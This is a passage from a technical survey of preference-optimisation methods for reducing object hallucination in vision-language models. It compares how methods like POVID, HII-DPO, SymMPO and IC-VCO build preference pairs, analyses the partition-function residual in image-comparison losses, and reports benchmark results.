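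The model can no longer use damage to the image as a shortcut, because both answers are paired with the intact photograph. But it can again learn the preference from text alone, by writing "fork" less often. The altered image serves only to elicit errors that this particular model tends to make, and sometimes it elicits none. If the model describes the blurred image as "A plate of food with broccoli", the dispreferred answer is true, and the pair teaches the model to mention more.

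### Early versions

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which gets dispreferred answers from two sources. The preferred answers are 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4V first rewrote these to include plausible errors, such as wrong attributes, wrong relations, or added objects that often appear with those in the image. Later in training, the model also produces errors itself from an image with diffusion noise. At each position, it receives the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred answer, and its most likely next token goes into the dispreferred answer, so the two answers overlap heavily.

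The amount of noise affects which word the model predicts. In one example, the text so far mentions a knife, and the correct next word is "plate". Moderate noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate", while heavy noise makes "pixel" the top prediction because the model starts to describe the noise. POVID's loss also evaluates the noise-induced answer with the noisy image and the chosen answer with the original, so it still mixes two images.

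Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, took the dispreferred answers from the model without its image. They had found that the image's influence on the next token fades as an answer gets longer, while invented objects become more frequent. Their decoding method, M3ID, counteracts this by favouring tokens that the image makes more likely. With $l_c$ for a token's log-probability with the image and $l_u$ for the same without it, M3ID scores the $t$-th token by

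$$l_c+\frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c-l_u),\qquad \gamma_t=e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the correction grows. M3ID skips the correction when the model is already confident. Suppose "fridge" has a probability of 0.3 with the image and 0.6 without it, and "toaster" has 0.2 and 0.05. When $\gamma_t=0.5$, the scores correspond to $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ for "fridge" and $0.2\times4=0.8$ for "toaster", so the model writes "toaster".

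DPO then used the answers decoded with M3ID as the chosen ones. On LLaVA 13B, M3ID reduced the percentage of invented objects in captions by 25% on its own and by 28% with DPO. Blind Preference Optimization also removes the image to obtain a dispreferred answer.

### Why it matters who wrote the answers

Unlike POVID's other source of dispreferred answers, GPT-4V may make errors that the model being trained never would. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO works well only on answers the model could plausibly have written. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, and off-policy otherwise.

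They make two theoretical arguments. The first is that DPO's KL penalty prevents it from ever teaching an answer to which the reference model gives a probability near zero, because giving that answer any real probability makes the KL divergence grow without limit.

A language model gives every answer some probability, so "never" is too strong. Suppose the reference probability is $e^{-100}$ and the trained model raises it to 1%. This adds only about $0.01\times(100-4.6)\approx0.95$ to the KL divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, the change improves the objective if the answer's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about 9.5, which is large but finite. A fixed threshold also works poorly for long answers. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of about $e^{-51}$, even though the model could easily write it.

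The second argument is that the DPO gradient can shrink almost to zero while the chosen answer is still very unlikely. A few updates can multiply such an answer's probability many times, which makes its implicit reward large. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, which sets the size of each DPO step, then approaches zero. For example, an answer that rises from $e^{-200}$ to $e^{-150}$ gains a reward of 5 when $\beta=0.1$. If the rejected answer's reward is still zero, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007, though the model still almost never writes the chosen answer.

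To test this, Yang, Luo and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 answer questions and GPT-4V correct the answers with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tuned the model on these corrections and on existing good answers. The fine-tuned model served as both the starting point and the reference for preference training, so the chosen answers were no longer unlikely. Their loss includes versions of mDPO's image reward and margin losses. The table shows the AMBER hallucination rate, followed in brackets by the percentage of Object HalBench answers with an invented object:

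| Training on 4,800 examples | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 (55.7) | 31.8 (51.0) |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 (28.0) | 21.4 (31.3) |
| Preference training only | 22.6 (23.0) | 27.5 (32.7) |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 11.6 (13.0) | 12.8 (16.3) |

Fine-tuning followed by preference training is clearly best, but this doesn't show that preference training fails on off-policy answers. For the 7B model, preference training lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without prior fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it. The 13B results support that claim better, with reductions of 4.3 and 8.6 points. In three of the four comparisons, preference training removed a larger share of the remaining faulty answers when it followed fine-tuning. Some of the benefit may come from training on good answers twice.

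Measurements on 200 heavily corrected answers support the conclusion better than they support the proposed mechanism, in which a large reward shuts off the gradient. Preference training alone hardly changed the probabilities of these answers, while the combined method raised them considerably. But if the gradient had shut off this way, the probabilities should first have risen noticeably, unless most of the gap between preferred and dispreferred answers came from the dispreferred ones becoming less likely. Slow learning seems to explain the small change under preference training at least as well.

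The low hallucination rates came with lower coverage. The 7B model's coverage on AMBER rose from 51.6% to 52.8% with fine-tuning alone, then fell to 47.9% after preference training.

Tests of POVID give mixed evidence on whether training against errors written by another model reduces hallucination. Yang, Luo and colleagues tested the released POVID model and found an AMBER hallucination rate of 34.3%, compared with 34.7% for the base model. *HII-DPO*, a 2026 paper on masked images, reports 28.7% for POVID and 35.5% for the base model. The comparisons in *HII-DPO* use either released models or released data, so the two papers may not have tested the same POVID model.

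### Enhanced and impaired views

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write both answers, and makes one better than the other by giving the model a better view of the image for the chosen answer and a worse view for the dispreferred one. The method starts from cases in which the model attends to the right place but still answers wrongly. It uses images and questions from RLHF-V but not its human corrections. Each example yields two text pairs.

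For the first pair, the model is prompted to locate the relevant region before answering. The model's attention then shows which image patches influenced the answer, and a search over boxes of different sizes selects the region to crop. The model writes the preferred answer from the full image and the crop, and the dispreferred answer from the image with that region partly erased. DPO then compares the two answers given the original image.

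The second pair is meant to make the model less sensitive to noise. The dispreferred answer is generated from a noisy copy of the image. The chosen answer comes from a decoding method similar to M3ID, which favours tokens that the clean image supports more strongly than the noisy one. Here DPO conditions both answers on the noisy image, so the model learns to give the clean-image answer despite the noise. This is useful if the evidence is still visible through the noise, but otherwise it teaches the model to state details it can't see, which the training is supposed to prevent.

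Filters remove pairs whose text is unnatural or whose answers differ too much or too little in probability. They do not check whether the chosen answer is correct. The model is more likely to answer correctly from a closer view, but if it misreads the crop, it trains on its own mistake.

Zhang and colleagues add a calibration loss to the first pair. With $m^+$ for the image plus its crop and $m^-$ for the image with the region erased, it is

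$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m^+,t)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m^-,t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m^+,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m^-,t)}\Big)$$

The second term contains only the reference model, so it is constant during training. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the chosen answer more likely with the enhanced view than with the impaired one. The loss again compares two images, and the model can again lower it just by making the answer less likely with the impaired view.

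The full method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on the human corrections lowered it only to 34.5%. On MMHal-Bench the rate fell from 62% to 56%, a difference of about six questions. Newer models improved less on AMBER. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9%, and the 3B version's fell from 39.1% to 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage.

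They report a rate of 29.3% for the full method on AMBER in their ablation, but 26.7% elsewhere, and don't explain the difference. In the ablation, the rate was 34.7% without the first kind of pair, 33.6% without the second, and 33.1% without the calibration loss. If 29.3% is the right comparison, more than half of the improvement over the base model depends on the calibration loss, so the elicited answers account for only part of it.

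Other tests also show that the model uses the relevant region better. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, training raised the ratio of average attention inside the answer's box to average attention outside it from 14.7 to 18.7. Among examples with strongly focused attention, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1%, compared with 65.7% after DPO on human corrections. These accuracies may be measured on different questions for each model, because training changes which examples pass the attention threshold.

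Zhang and colleagues adopt the on-policy argument and call their pairs on-policy by definition. This isn't quite right for the first pair, because the model wrote the chosen answer with a crop and a special prompt. DPO uses the answer's probability given the original image and question, which could be much lower. They also claim that a near-zero reference probability by itself makes the implicit reward infinite, but the reward starts at zero however unlikely the answer is.

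ViPSy (Vision-driven Preference Synthesis) also draws on variants of an image, using them as a source of visual cues for its preference pairs.

### Objects the model expects to see

Erasing a random part of an image may not provoke a hallucination. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore look for images where the model still names a missing object, such as the sink in a bathroom without one. They call these hallucination-inducing images.

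The object detector GroundingDINO first finds objects from COCO's 80 categories. The method masks the objects in one category and runs the detector again, repeating both steps until the detector finds no more of them. The vision-language model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the image qualifies for that model.

The model also writes both answers in each training pair. It describes the masked image one sentence at a time, and the detector checks for the objects named in each candidate sentence. The two answers share the same beginning. The preferred answer then continues with a sentence whose objects the detector finds, and the dispreferred answer with a sentence that names at least one object it doesn't find. For the bathroom, the preferred sentence might mention the mirror, and the dispreferred one a sink.

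Unlike the first kind of pair in P²-DPO, these pairs keep the altered image in the loss, so DPO compares the two answers given the masked image. This is necessary because the original bathroom does have a sink, and using the original image would penalize a true statement. The answers are also strictly on-policy, since the model wrote them for the same image that the loss uses.

Yang, Guo and colleagues built the training pairs from 8,000 photographs and trained LLaVA-1.5 for one epoch. The share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.0% for the 7B model and from 46.0% to 2.9% for the 13B model. The AMBER hallucination rate fell from 35.5% to 13.5% for the 7B model and from 31.9% to 11.4% for the 13B model. The improvement may be larger on Object HalBench partly because that benchmark uses the same 80 categories as the training data. Again there are no coverage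 figures, so some of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects.

Most of the benefit remains even when the images are not chosen to provoke hallucinations. When the researchers masked random objects but kept the rest of the method, the 7B model reached 9.3% on Object HalBench and 15.8% on AMBER. Comparing whole answers instead of single sentences gave 12.5% and 16.9%. Careful checking and short, matched pairs seem to matter at least as much as the choice of image.

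### The Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark

The researchers used the same masking method to build the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH), a test set of about 800 COCO images. They kept only images that had misled every model in a group from the LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL families. In one task, the model must say whether the missing object is visible, and in the other, it must describe the image in detail. The score is the percentage of answers in which the model claims the object is there.

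| Model | Yes-or-no question | Description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| with mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| with RE-ALIGN | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| with HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6 | 47.0 |
| with HII-DPO | 2.2 | 17.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL almost always answers the direct question correctly, yet mentions the missing object in nearly half of its descriptions. It can evidently detect that the object is absent, so the error must arise while it generates the description. This is strong evidence that the model tends to add objects that usually appear in such scenes.

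MOH is less convincing as a comparison of training methods. HII-DPO trained its model on different photographs but with the same kind of mask, so the model may have learned to leave out the expected object when an image is masked. The object is also never visible in the images for the yes-or-no task, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also used their masked images in the other way, as dispreferred images in the image reward loss. They added these image pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that compares single sentences. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are percentages, except for MM-Vet, a test of general ability scored out of 100:

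| Measure | SENTINEL | SENTINEL with image pairs | HII-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 14.6 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| MOH, descriptions | 38.8 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| VQAv2 accuracy (questions about photographs) | 78.4 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| ScienceQA accuracy | 69.2 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| MM-Vet score | 32.6 | 32.2 | 33.8 |

Comparing two images reduced hallucination much more than comparing two answers but did slightly worse on general questions. The researchers suggest that the image reward loss makes the model overly cautious because, when the masked image is present, it penalizes the whole chosen answer, including the parts that are still true. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image pairs, because the middle column combines them with SENTINEL's text pairs, while HII-DPO uses only its own pairs.

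## The problem with comparing rewards across two images

The image reward loss reuses DPO's formula, but that formula's derivation covers only pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* sets out this objection in detail, and Deng and colleagues make it the main reason for their method IC-VCO. The objection is mathematically correct, but it is less clear how much the flaw matters in practice.

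### The term that does not cancel

In DPO's derivation, the reward of an answer is its implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which here means the image $m$ and the question $t$:

$$r(m,y)=\hat r(m,y)+\beta\log Z(m,t)$$

With two answers to one image, the extra terms are identical and cancel:

$$\begin{aligned}r(m,y_w)-r(m,y_l)&=\big[\hat r(m,y_w)+\beta\log Z(m,t)\big]-\big[\hat r(m,y_l)+\beta\log Z(m,t)\big]\\&=\hat r(m,y_w)-\hat r(m,y_l)\end{aligned}$$

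With one answer and two images, they differ:

$$\begin{aligned}r(m,y_w)-r(m',y_w)&=\big[\hat r(m,y_w)+\beta\log Z(m,t)\big]-\big[\hat r(m',y_w)+\beta\log Z(m',t)\big]\\&=\hat r(m,y_w)-\hat r(m',y_w)+\beta\log\frac{Z(m,t)}{Z(m',t)}\end{aligned}$$

The last term, the residual, is zero only if the two partition functions are equal, but the image reward loss leaves it out. This omission is easy to miss. Li and colleagues, whose method MISP-DPO uses several dispreferred images, describe $Z$ as depending on the prompt and drop it while the prompt is fixed. They then vary the image, which is part of the prompt.

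Take the photograph of broccoli and carrots again, with its edited copy that shows potatoes instead. Suppose that partway through training the implicit rewards of two captions are as follows:

| | "Broccoli and carrots" | "Broccoli and potatoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image (carrots) | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Edited image (potatoes) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The full reward is the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z$, which has one value for the whole top row and another for the whole bottom row, say 0.2 and 1.0. Comparisons along a row stay the same, so with the original image the carrots caption still leads by 0.7. Comparisons down a column change. For the carrots caption, the original image leads by 0.5 in implicit reward, but the residual is $0.2-1.0=-0.8$, so the true difference is −0.3 and the model does not yet favour the original image.

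Omitting the residual changes the weight on the gradient. Let $u$ be the apparent difference and $c$ the residual. The image reward loss multiplies the gradient of $u$ by $\sigma(-u)$, while the derived loss would multiply it by $\sigma(-(u+c))$. Here the weight should be $\sigma(0.3)=0.57$, but the image reward loss uses $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$, about a third less. For the potatoes caption, where the edited image is the preferred one, the residual has the opposite sign, so the correct weight is $\sigma(-1.3)=0.21$. The image reward loss again uses 0.38.

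### How much the objection establishes

The residual changes the size of a pair's gradient but never its direction, because $\sigma$ is always positive. The image reward loss therefore gives some pairs too much weight and others too little, but its gradient always pushes to widen the gap in the direction given by the label.

Deng and colleagues describe the residual as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each example. This would matter most if the labels were probabilities. If 70% of judges preferred the original image, the exact loss would be lowest at $u+c=0.85$ and the image reward loss at $u=0.85$, so the two losses would train different models. In the usual data sets, the original image is always preferred, and both losses keep widening the gap, with gradients that shrink as it grows.

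A rough calculation suggests that the residual should cause less trouble with a realistic edit than with an image ruined by noise. The term $\beta\log Z$ lies between the lowest and highest rewards available for an image, and it is high when the reference model has a fair chance of giving a good answer. Suppose correct captions have a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model gives the correct caption a probability of 0.6 with the original image and 0.3 with the edited one, the two terms are 0.95 and 0.88. The residual is then 0.07, which changes the weight at the start of training only from 0.50 to 0.48. If the altered image is instead so noisy that no caption has a reward above 0.2, the residual is at least 0.75 and the correct starting weight is at most 0.32.

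That calculation assumes that correct answers to different images earn similar rewards. Ordinary preference pairs cannot confirm this because they compare answers to the same image, and adding a constant to every reward for that image does not change those comparisons.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) defends a loss of the same form, called Image DPO, in which the dispreferred images are blurred, pixelated or edited copies. It makes the familiar argument that the model must use the image because only the image varies. It also gives a formal argument, which applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole combinations of question, image and answer, then derives an upper bound using Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions. Minimising that bound is equivalent to minimising the Image DPO loss.

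A simpler bound shows what an argument of this type can and cannot do:

$$-\log\sigma(u+c)\;\le\;-\log\sigma(u)+\max(0,-c)$$

The left side is the exact loss for one pair, and the right side is the image reward loss plus a number that training cannot change, so minimising the right side is the same as minimising the image reward loss. In the carrots example, the exact loss is 0.85 and the bound is $0.47+0.80=1.27$. For a single pair, anything that lowers one side lowers the other. But all pairs share the same model weights, and when pairs conflict, minimising the bound may lead to a different compromise than minimising the exact loss. The bound therefore justifies using the image reward loss as an approximation to DPO, but the two are not equivalent.

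The loss also has a contrastive interpretation, offered here as analysis rather than as a published derivation. Imagine that someone picks one of two images at random and the model writes answer $y$ about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the image was $m$ is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)+\pi_\theta(y\mid m',t)}=\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m',t)\big)$$

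The image reward loss scores this guess, except that it multiplies the difference by $\beta$ and measures it relative to the reference model. Guessing the image doesn't require a reward, so the loss isn't missing a partition function. Training a model to give answers that reveal which image they describe is a reasonable goal whether or not it follows from DPO.

The loss gives up DPO's link to the original objective of earning high reward while staying close to the reference model. It also doesn't control which answer the model favours for a given image, so it still needs a text loss alongside it.

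### Swapping the roles of the images

S-VCO, the method of *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, openly replaces the idea of a preferred image with a contrastive one. Let $y$ be the correct answer for image $m$, $y'$ the correct answer for the contradictory image $m'$, and $\varnothing$ the absence of an image. The first loss rewards attention to the matching image, and the second rewards rejection of the contradictory one:

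$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y)=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y)-\hat r(\varnothing,y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y)=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,y)-\hat r(m',y)\big)$$

The method allows a different $\beta$ in each. It then swaps the roles of the two images and adds everything up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m',y')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m,y')$$

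The residual remains, because removing the image changes the prompt just as replacing it does. The first loss omits $\beta\log\big(Z(m,t)/Z(\varnothing,t)\big)$, and each of the others omits a similar term. If all four losses use the same $\beta$, the omitted terms sum to zero, but they do not cancel in the total loss because each belongs inside its own $\log\sigma$.

S-VCO nevertheless did better than DPO, which has no residual, when both used the same set of minimal contrasts. S-VCO improved LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B by 8.6% on average, while DPO and mDPO each improved it by 4.7%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average improvement was 12.2% with S-VCO, 7.5% with DPO and 1.4% with mDPO. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave on the correct answers for both images lowered the average by 2.0%, so S-VCO's gain does not come merely from training on more correct answers.

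Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, combine both types of comparison in a method called JoMPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JoMPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m;\,y\succ y')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m';\,y'\succ y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}(y;\,m\succ\varnothing\succ m')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}(y';\,m'\succ\varnothing\succ m)$$

The two DPO losses compare answers to the same image, so they have no residual. The two ranking losses use the same listwise formula as LPOI, with scores that omit $\beta\log Z$, so they still have the problem. The ranking losses seem to help anyway. Removing them raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 20.8% to 24.0% on AMBER and from 43% to 47% on MMHal-Bench. With the full method, 12.3% of Object HalBench answers mentioned an invented object, compared with 28.3% for DPO on the same 5,000 pairs.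 Coverage on AMBER was almost the same (58.9% and 59.0%).

### Comparing answers under each image

SymMPO removes the residual by comparing only answers to the same image. In the grid of captions and images, it works along the rows instead of down the columns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y)-\hat r(m,y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',y')-\hat r(m',y)\big)$$

Each difference involves a single image, so its partition function cancels, as in DPO. The loss still forces the model to use the image, because each answer is correct for one image and wrong for the other. If the model preferred the same caption for both images, one term would fall but the other would rise by more. S-VCO's reversed pairs similarly penalize a model that simply rejects edited images.

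The rows and columns are also more closely related than the dispute suggests. In the example, the row differences are 0.7 and 0.3, and the column differences are 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 1.0. The totals always match because each adds the two rewards for correct combinations and subtracts the two for incorrect ones. When training starts, every weight is 0.5, so the two losses have exactly the same gradient over a complete set of swapped pairs. The gradients differ only later, as the losses begin to weight the differences unequally.

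SymMPO adds a consistency loss, which asks the correct answer to win by the same amount under both images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,t)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid m,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid m,t)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid m',t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid m',t)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m',t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m',t)}\right)^2$$

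The argument for this is that similar images should produce similar gaps. That is plausible for a clean edit but less so for two separate photographs. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ plus a margin loss for the correct answer under each image.

The drawback of this design is that the second image needs its own correct answer. In SymMPO's pipeline, one model captions the image in detail, and another sorts the claims in sampled answers by whether they agree with the caption or contradict it. The second model then rewrites the two groups as a good answer and a bad one. Some images have no useful answer. SymMPO did better than mDPO with four of the five kinds of altered image tested, but not with black images.

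With the standard similar photographs, the two methods compare as follows for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percentages:

| Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0 | 12.9 |
| mDPO | 50.0 | 19.9 |
| SymMPO | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| SymMPO without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| SymMPO without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ | 54.2 | 21.1 |
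| SymMPO without margin losses | 59.4 | 21.6 |

The symmetric comparison seems to help on MMHal-Bench, though by only seven questions, and it doesn't help on Object HalBench. The SymMPO researchers suspect that their captions describe fine details poorly, which would hurt long descriptions most. Even the gain on MMHal-Bench is weak evidence about the partition function, because SymMPO's loss also learns from the second image's correct answer, which mDPO's image loss doesn't use.

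### Both images in one prompt

IC-VCO keeps the direct comparison between images but puts both in the same prompt. Let $M=[m,m']$ be the two images in random order, and $\hat t$ the question with an added instruction to answer about the first or the second image, whichever is $m$. The model then chooses between two answers:

$$p_{\text{multi}}=\sigma\big(\hat r(M,\hat t,y)-\hat r(M,\hat t,y')\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\log p_{\text{multi}}$$

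Both answers have the same images and instruction, so $Z(M,\hat t)$ cancels. In a second comparison, the instruction refers to the other image and the preference is reversed. For the broccoli pair, the model receives images of both plates and must choose the carrots caption when the instruction refers to one plate and the potatoes caption when it refers to the other.

Users normally supply one image, so the method also trains on single images. It applies ordinary DPO to $y$ and $y'$ with $m$ alone, which gives a probability $p_{\text{single}}$. This comparison and its reverse are the same as the row comparison in SymMPO, except that on edited pairs they count only the words that differ because of the edit.

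A distillation loss then moves the single-image preference towards the two-image one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=-\big[p_{\text{multi}}\log p_{\text{single}}+(1-p_{\text{multi}})\log(1-p_{\text{single}})\big]$$

It applies only when $p_{\text{multi}}>0.5$ and $p_{\text{single}}<p_{\text{multi}}$, that is, when the two-image comparison is right and more confident. Training treats $p_{\text{multi}}$ as a constant here, so that the better comparison does not drift towards the worse one. With margin losses for both settings, the loss for one choice of target is

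$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IC-VCO}}=\tfrac12\big[0.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi margin}})+1.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{single margin}})+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}\big]$$

The single-image losses thus have more than twice the weight of the two-image ones, and distillation has very little weight. Suppose $p_{\text{multi}}=0.8$ and $p_{\text{single}}=0.6$. Ignoring the common factor of one half, the DPO loss pushes up the single-image gap with a strength of $1.75\times0.4=0.70$, and distillation adds $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ in the same direction.

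During training, the two-image comparison ranked the answers correctly more often than the single-image one, but it also had a position bias. Near the end of training, its accuracy was 8.4 points higher when the target image came second rather than first, while the single-image accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. Random ordering spreads this bias across the data but does not remove it.

Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method while training LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on edited pairs. The score averages five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception:

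| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full IC-VCO | 63.35 |
| Without the conditions on distillation | 63.22 |
| Without treating $p_{\text{multi}}$ as a constant | 63.12 |
| Without restricting single-image DPO to edited words | 63.10 |
| Without distillation | 63.04 |
| Without the single-image losses | 62.69 |
| Without the margin losses | 61.15 |

Most of these differences are small. Raising the distillation threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 moved the score by up to 0.23 points, so drops of 0.13 to 0.31 points are weak evidence that a part matters. But removing the margin losses lowered the score by 2.20 points, more than three times as much as any other removal, and left IC-VCO below the 62.02 that mDPO reached on the same data with its own margin loss. The most valuable component is therefore one that mDPO already had, and it does not involve comparing images.

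The table has no version of IC-VCO without the two-image losses. The closest substitute is SymMPO, which Deng and colleagues ran without its ordinary DPO term and which scored 62.11. But about two thirds of IC-VCO's lead over SymMPO comes from one benchmark, BLINK, where many questions show several images. IC-VCO was trained on two-image prompts, both in this stage and in the earlier fine-tuning, so some of its lead may come from exposure to that format.

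### The mismatch test

To estimate how much the residual hurts performance in practice, Deng and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that holds the answer fixed and swaps the images. The image-swapping version scored 1.97 points lower on pairs with synthetic images and 0.56 points lower on edited pairs. The smaller gap for edited pairs is consistent with closer images having more similar partition functions.

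The test holds the data and base model constant and changes only whether the loss compares answers or images. It does not isolate the effect of the residual, because an image-swapping loss used alone also does not control how the model ranks answers to the same image, and the model needs that ranking to answer a question. The uncontrolled ranking could explain the lower scores even if every residual were zero.

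A companion test came closer. It used only two-image prompts and regrouped the pairs so that the same answer appeared under two instructions:

$$r(M,\hat t,y)\succ r(M,\hat t',y),\qquad r(M,\hat t',y')\succ r(M,\hat t,y')$$

Here $\hat t'$ names the other image. Only the instruction changes, but the partition functions no longer match. The score fell again, though by less. Deng and colleagues suggest that changing an instruction disturbs the model less than changing an image, and that seeing both images makes training more stable. But the regrouping also changes from rows to columns, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the first test's.

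The image reward loss shows little sign of doing harm when it is combined with a text loss and a margin loss. In the same experiments, mDPO scored 1.3 to 1.6 points above DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, although its margin loss may account for much of that. Across two base models and two kinds of image pair, mDPO and the reduced SymMPO were always within 0.2 points of each other, and each was ahead twice. If the residual did serious damage, SymMPO should have led consistently.

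Nobody measured the residual itself in these experiments. Deng and colleagues explain that the reward is only implicit, that the possible answers are endless, and that $Z$ depends on the model in training. The last reason conflicts with the SymMPO analysis, which treats $Z$ as independent of the trained weights. For a fixed true reward the SymMPO analysis is right, since $Z$ then depends only on that reward and the reference model. The more basic obstacle appears when one puts DPO's own expression for the reward into the definition of $Z$:

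$$Z(m,t)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,t)\,e^{r(m,y)/\beta}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)\,Z(m,t)=Z(m,t)$$

This is true for any value of $Z$, so the two models' probabilities contain no information about $Z$, and the rewards have to come from another source.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, show how to learn the missing term when such rewards exist. Their text data have one answer per prompt with a score, such as a thumbs-up, so there is no second answer to make $Z$ cancel. They train a separate value function $V(x)$ to estimate $\beta\log Z(x)$, together with the language model, by minimising

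$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Leaving $V$ out biases the gradient, but a single constant is enough if the correct value of $V$ is the same for every prompt. The image reward loss is exact under the matching condition, $V(m,t)=V(m',t)$.

With scored answers to both original and altered images, researchers could train such a value function and calculate the residual for each kind of alteration. Simply adding a trainable $V$ to the image reward loss would not work, because the loss would fall if $V$ gave every altered image a low value, even if the vision-language model did not change.

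## Training on easy pairs before hard ones

MFPO also orders its preference pairs by difficulty. Jiang and colleagues score how uncertain the model is about each example, sort the examples by that score, and split them into easy, medium and hard groups. They train on the easy group first and the hard group last, with the same three losses throughout.

Training on easy pairs first was introduced because joint training on text and image pairs was found to be unstable. One plausible cause is that altered images very close to their originals give weak, noisy gradients. If so, starting with easy pairs should give the first steps a clearer direction. However, the losses already shift the emphasis to harder pairs as the model learns the easy ones, so explicit sorting may add little.

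### The uncertainty score

Jiang and colleagues call their score semantic entropy, after a measure that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations in language models. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

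Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model describes the broccoli plate ten times. Eight answers mention broccoli and carrots, in various wordings, and two mention broccoli and a fork. The semantic entropy is $-(0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2)\approx0.50$. If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero, regardless of their length or wording.

The formula printed in the MFPO paper is different:

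$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th predicted token. It involves no sampling and no grouping by meaning, and it grows with the length of the answer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, scores 1.90. An answer of 4 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores only 1.39. The long, confident answer therefore ranks as harder than the short, uncertain one.

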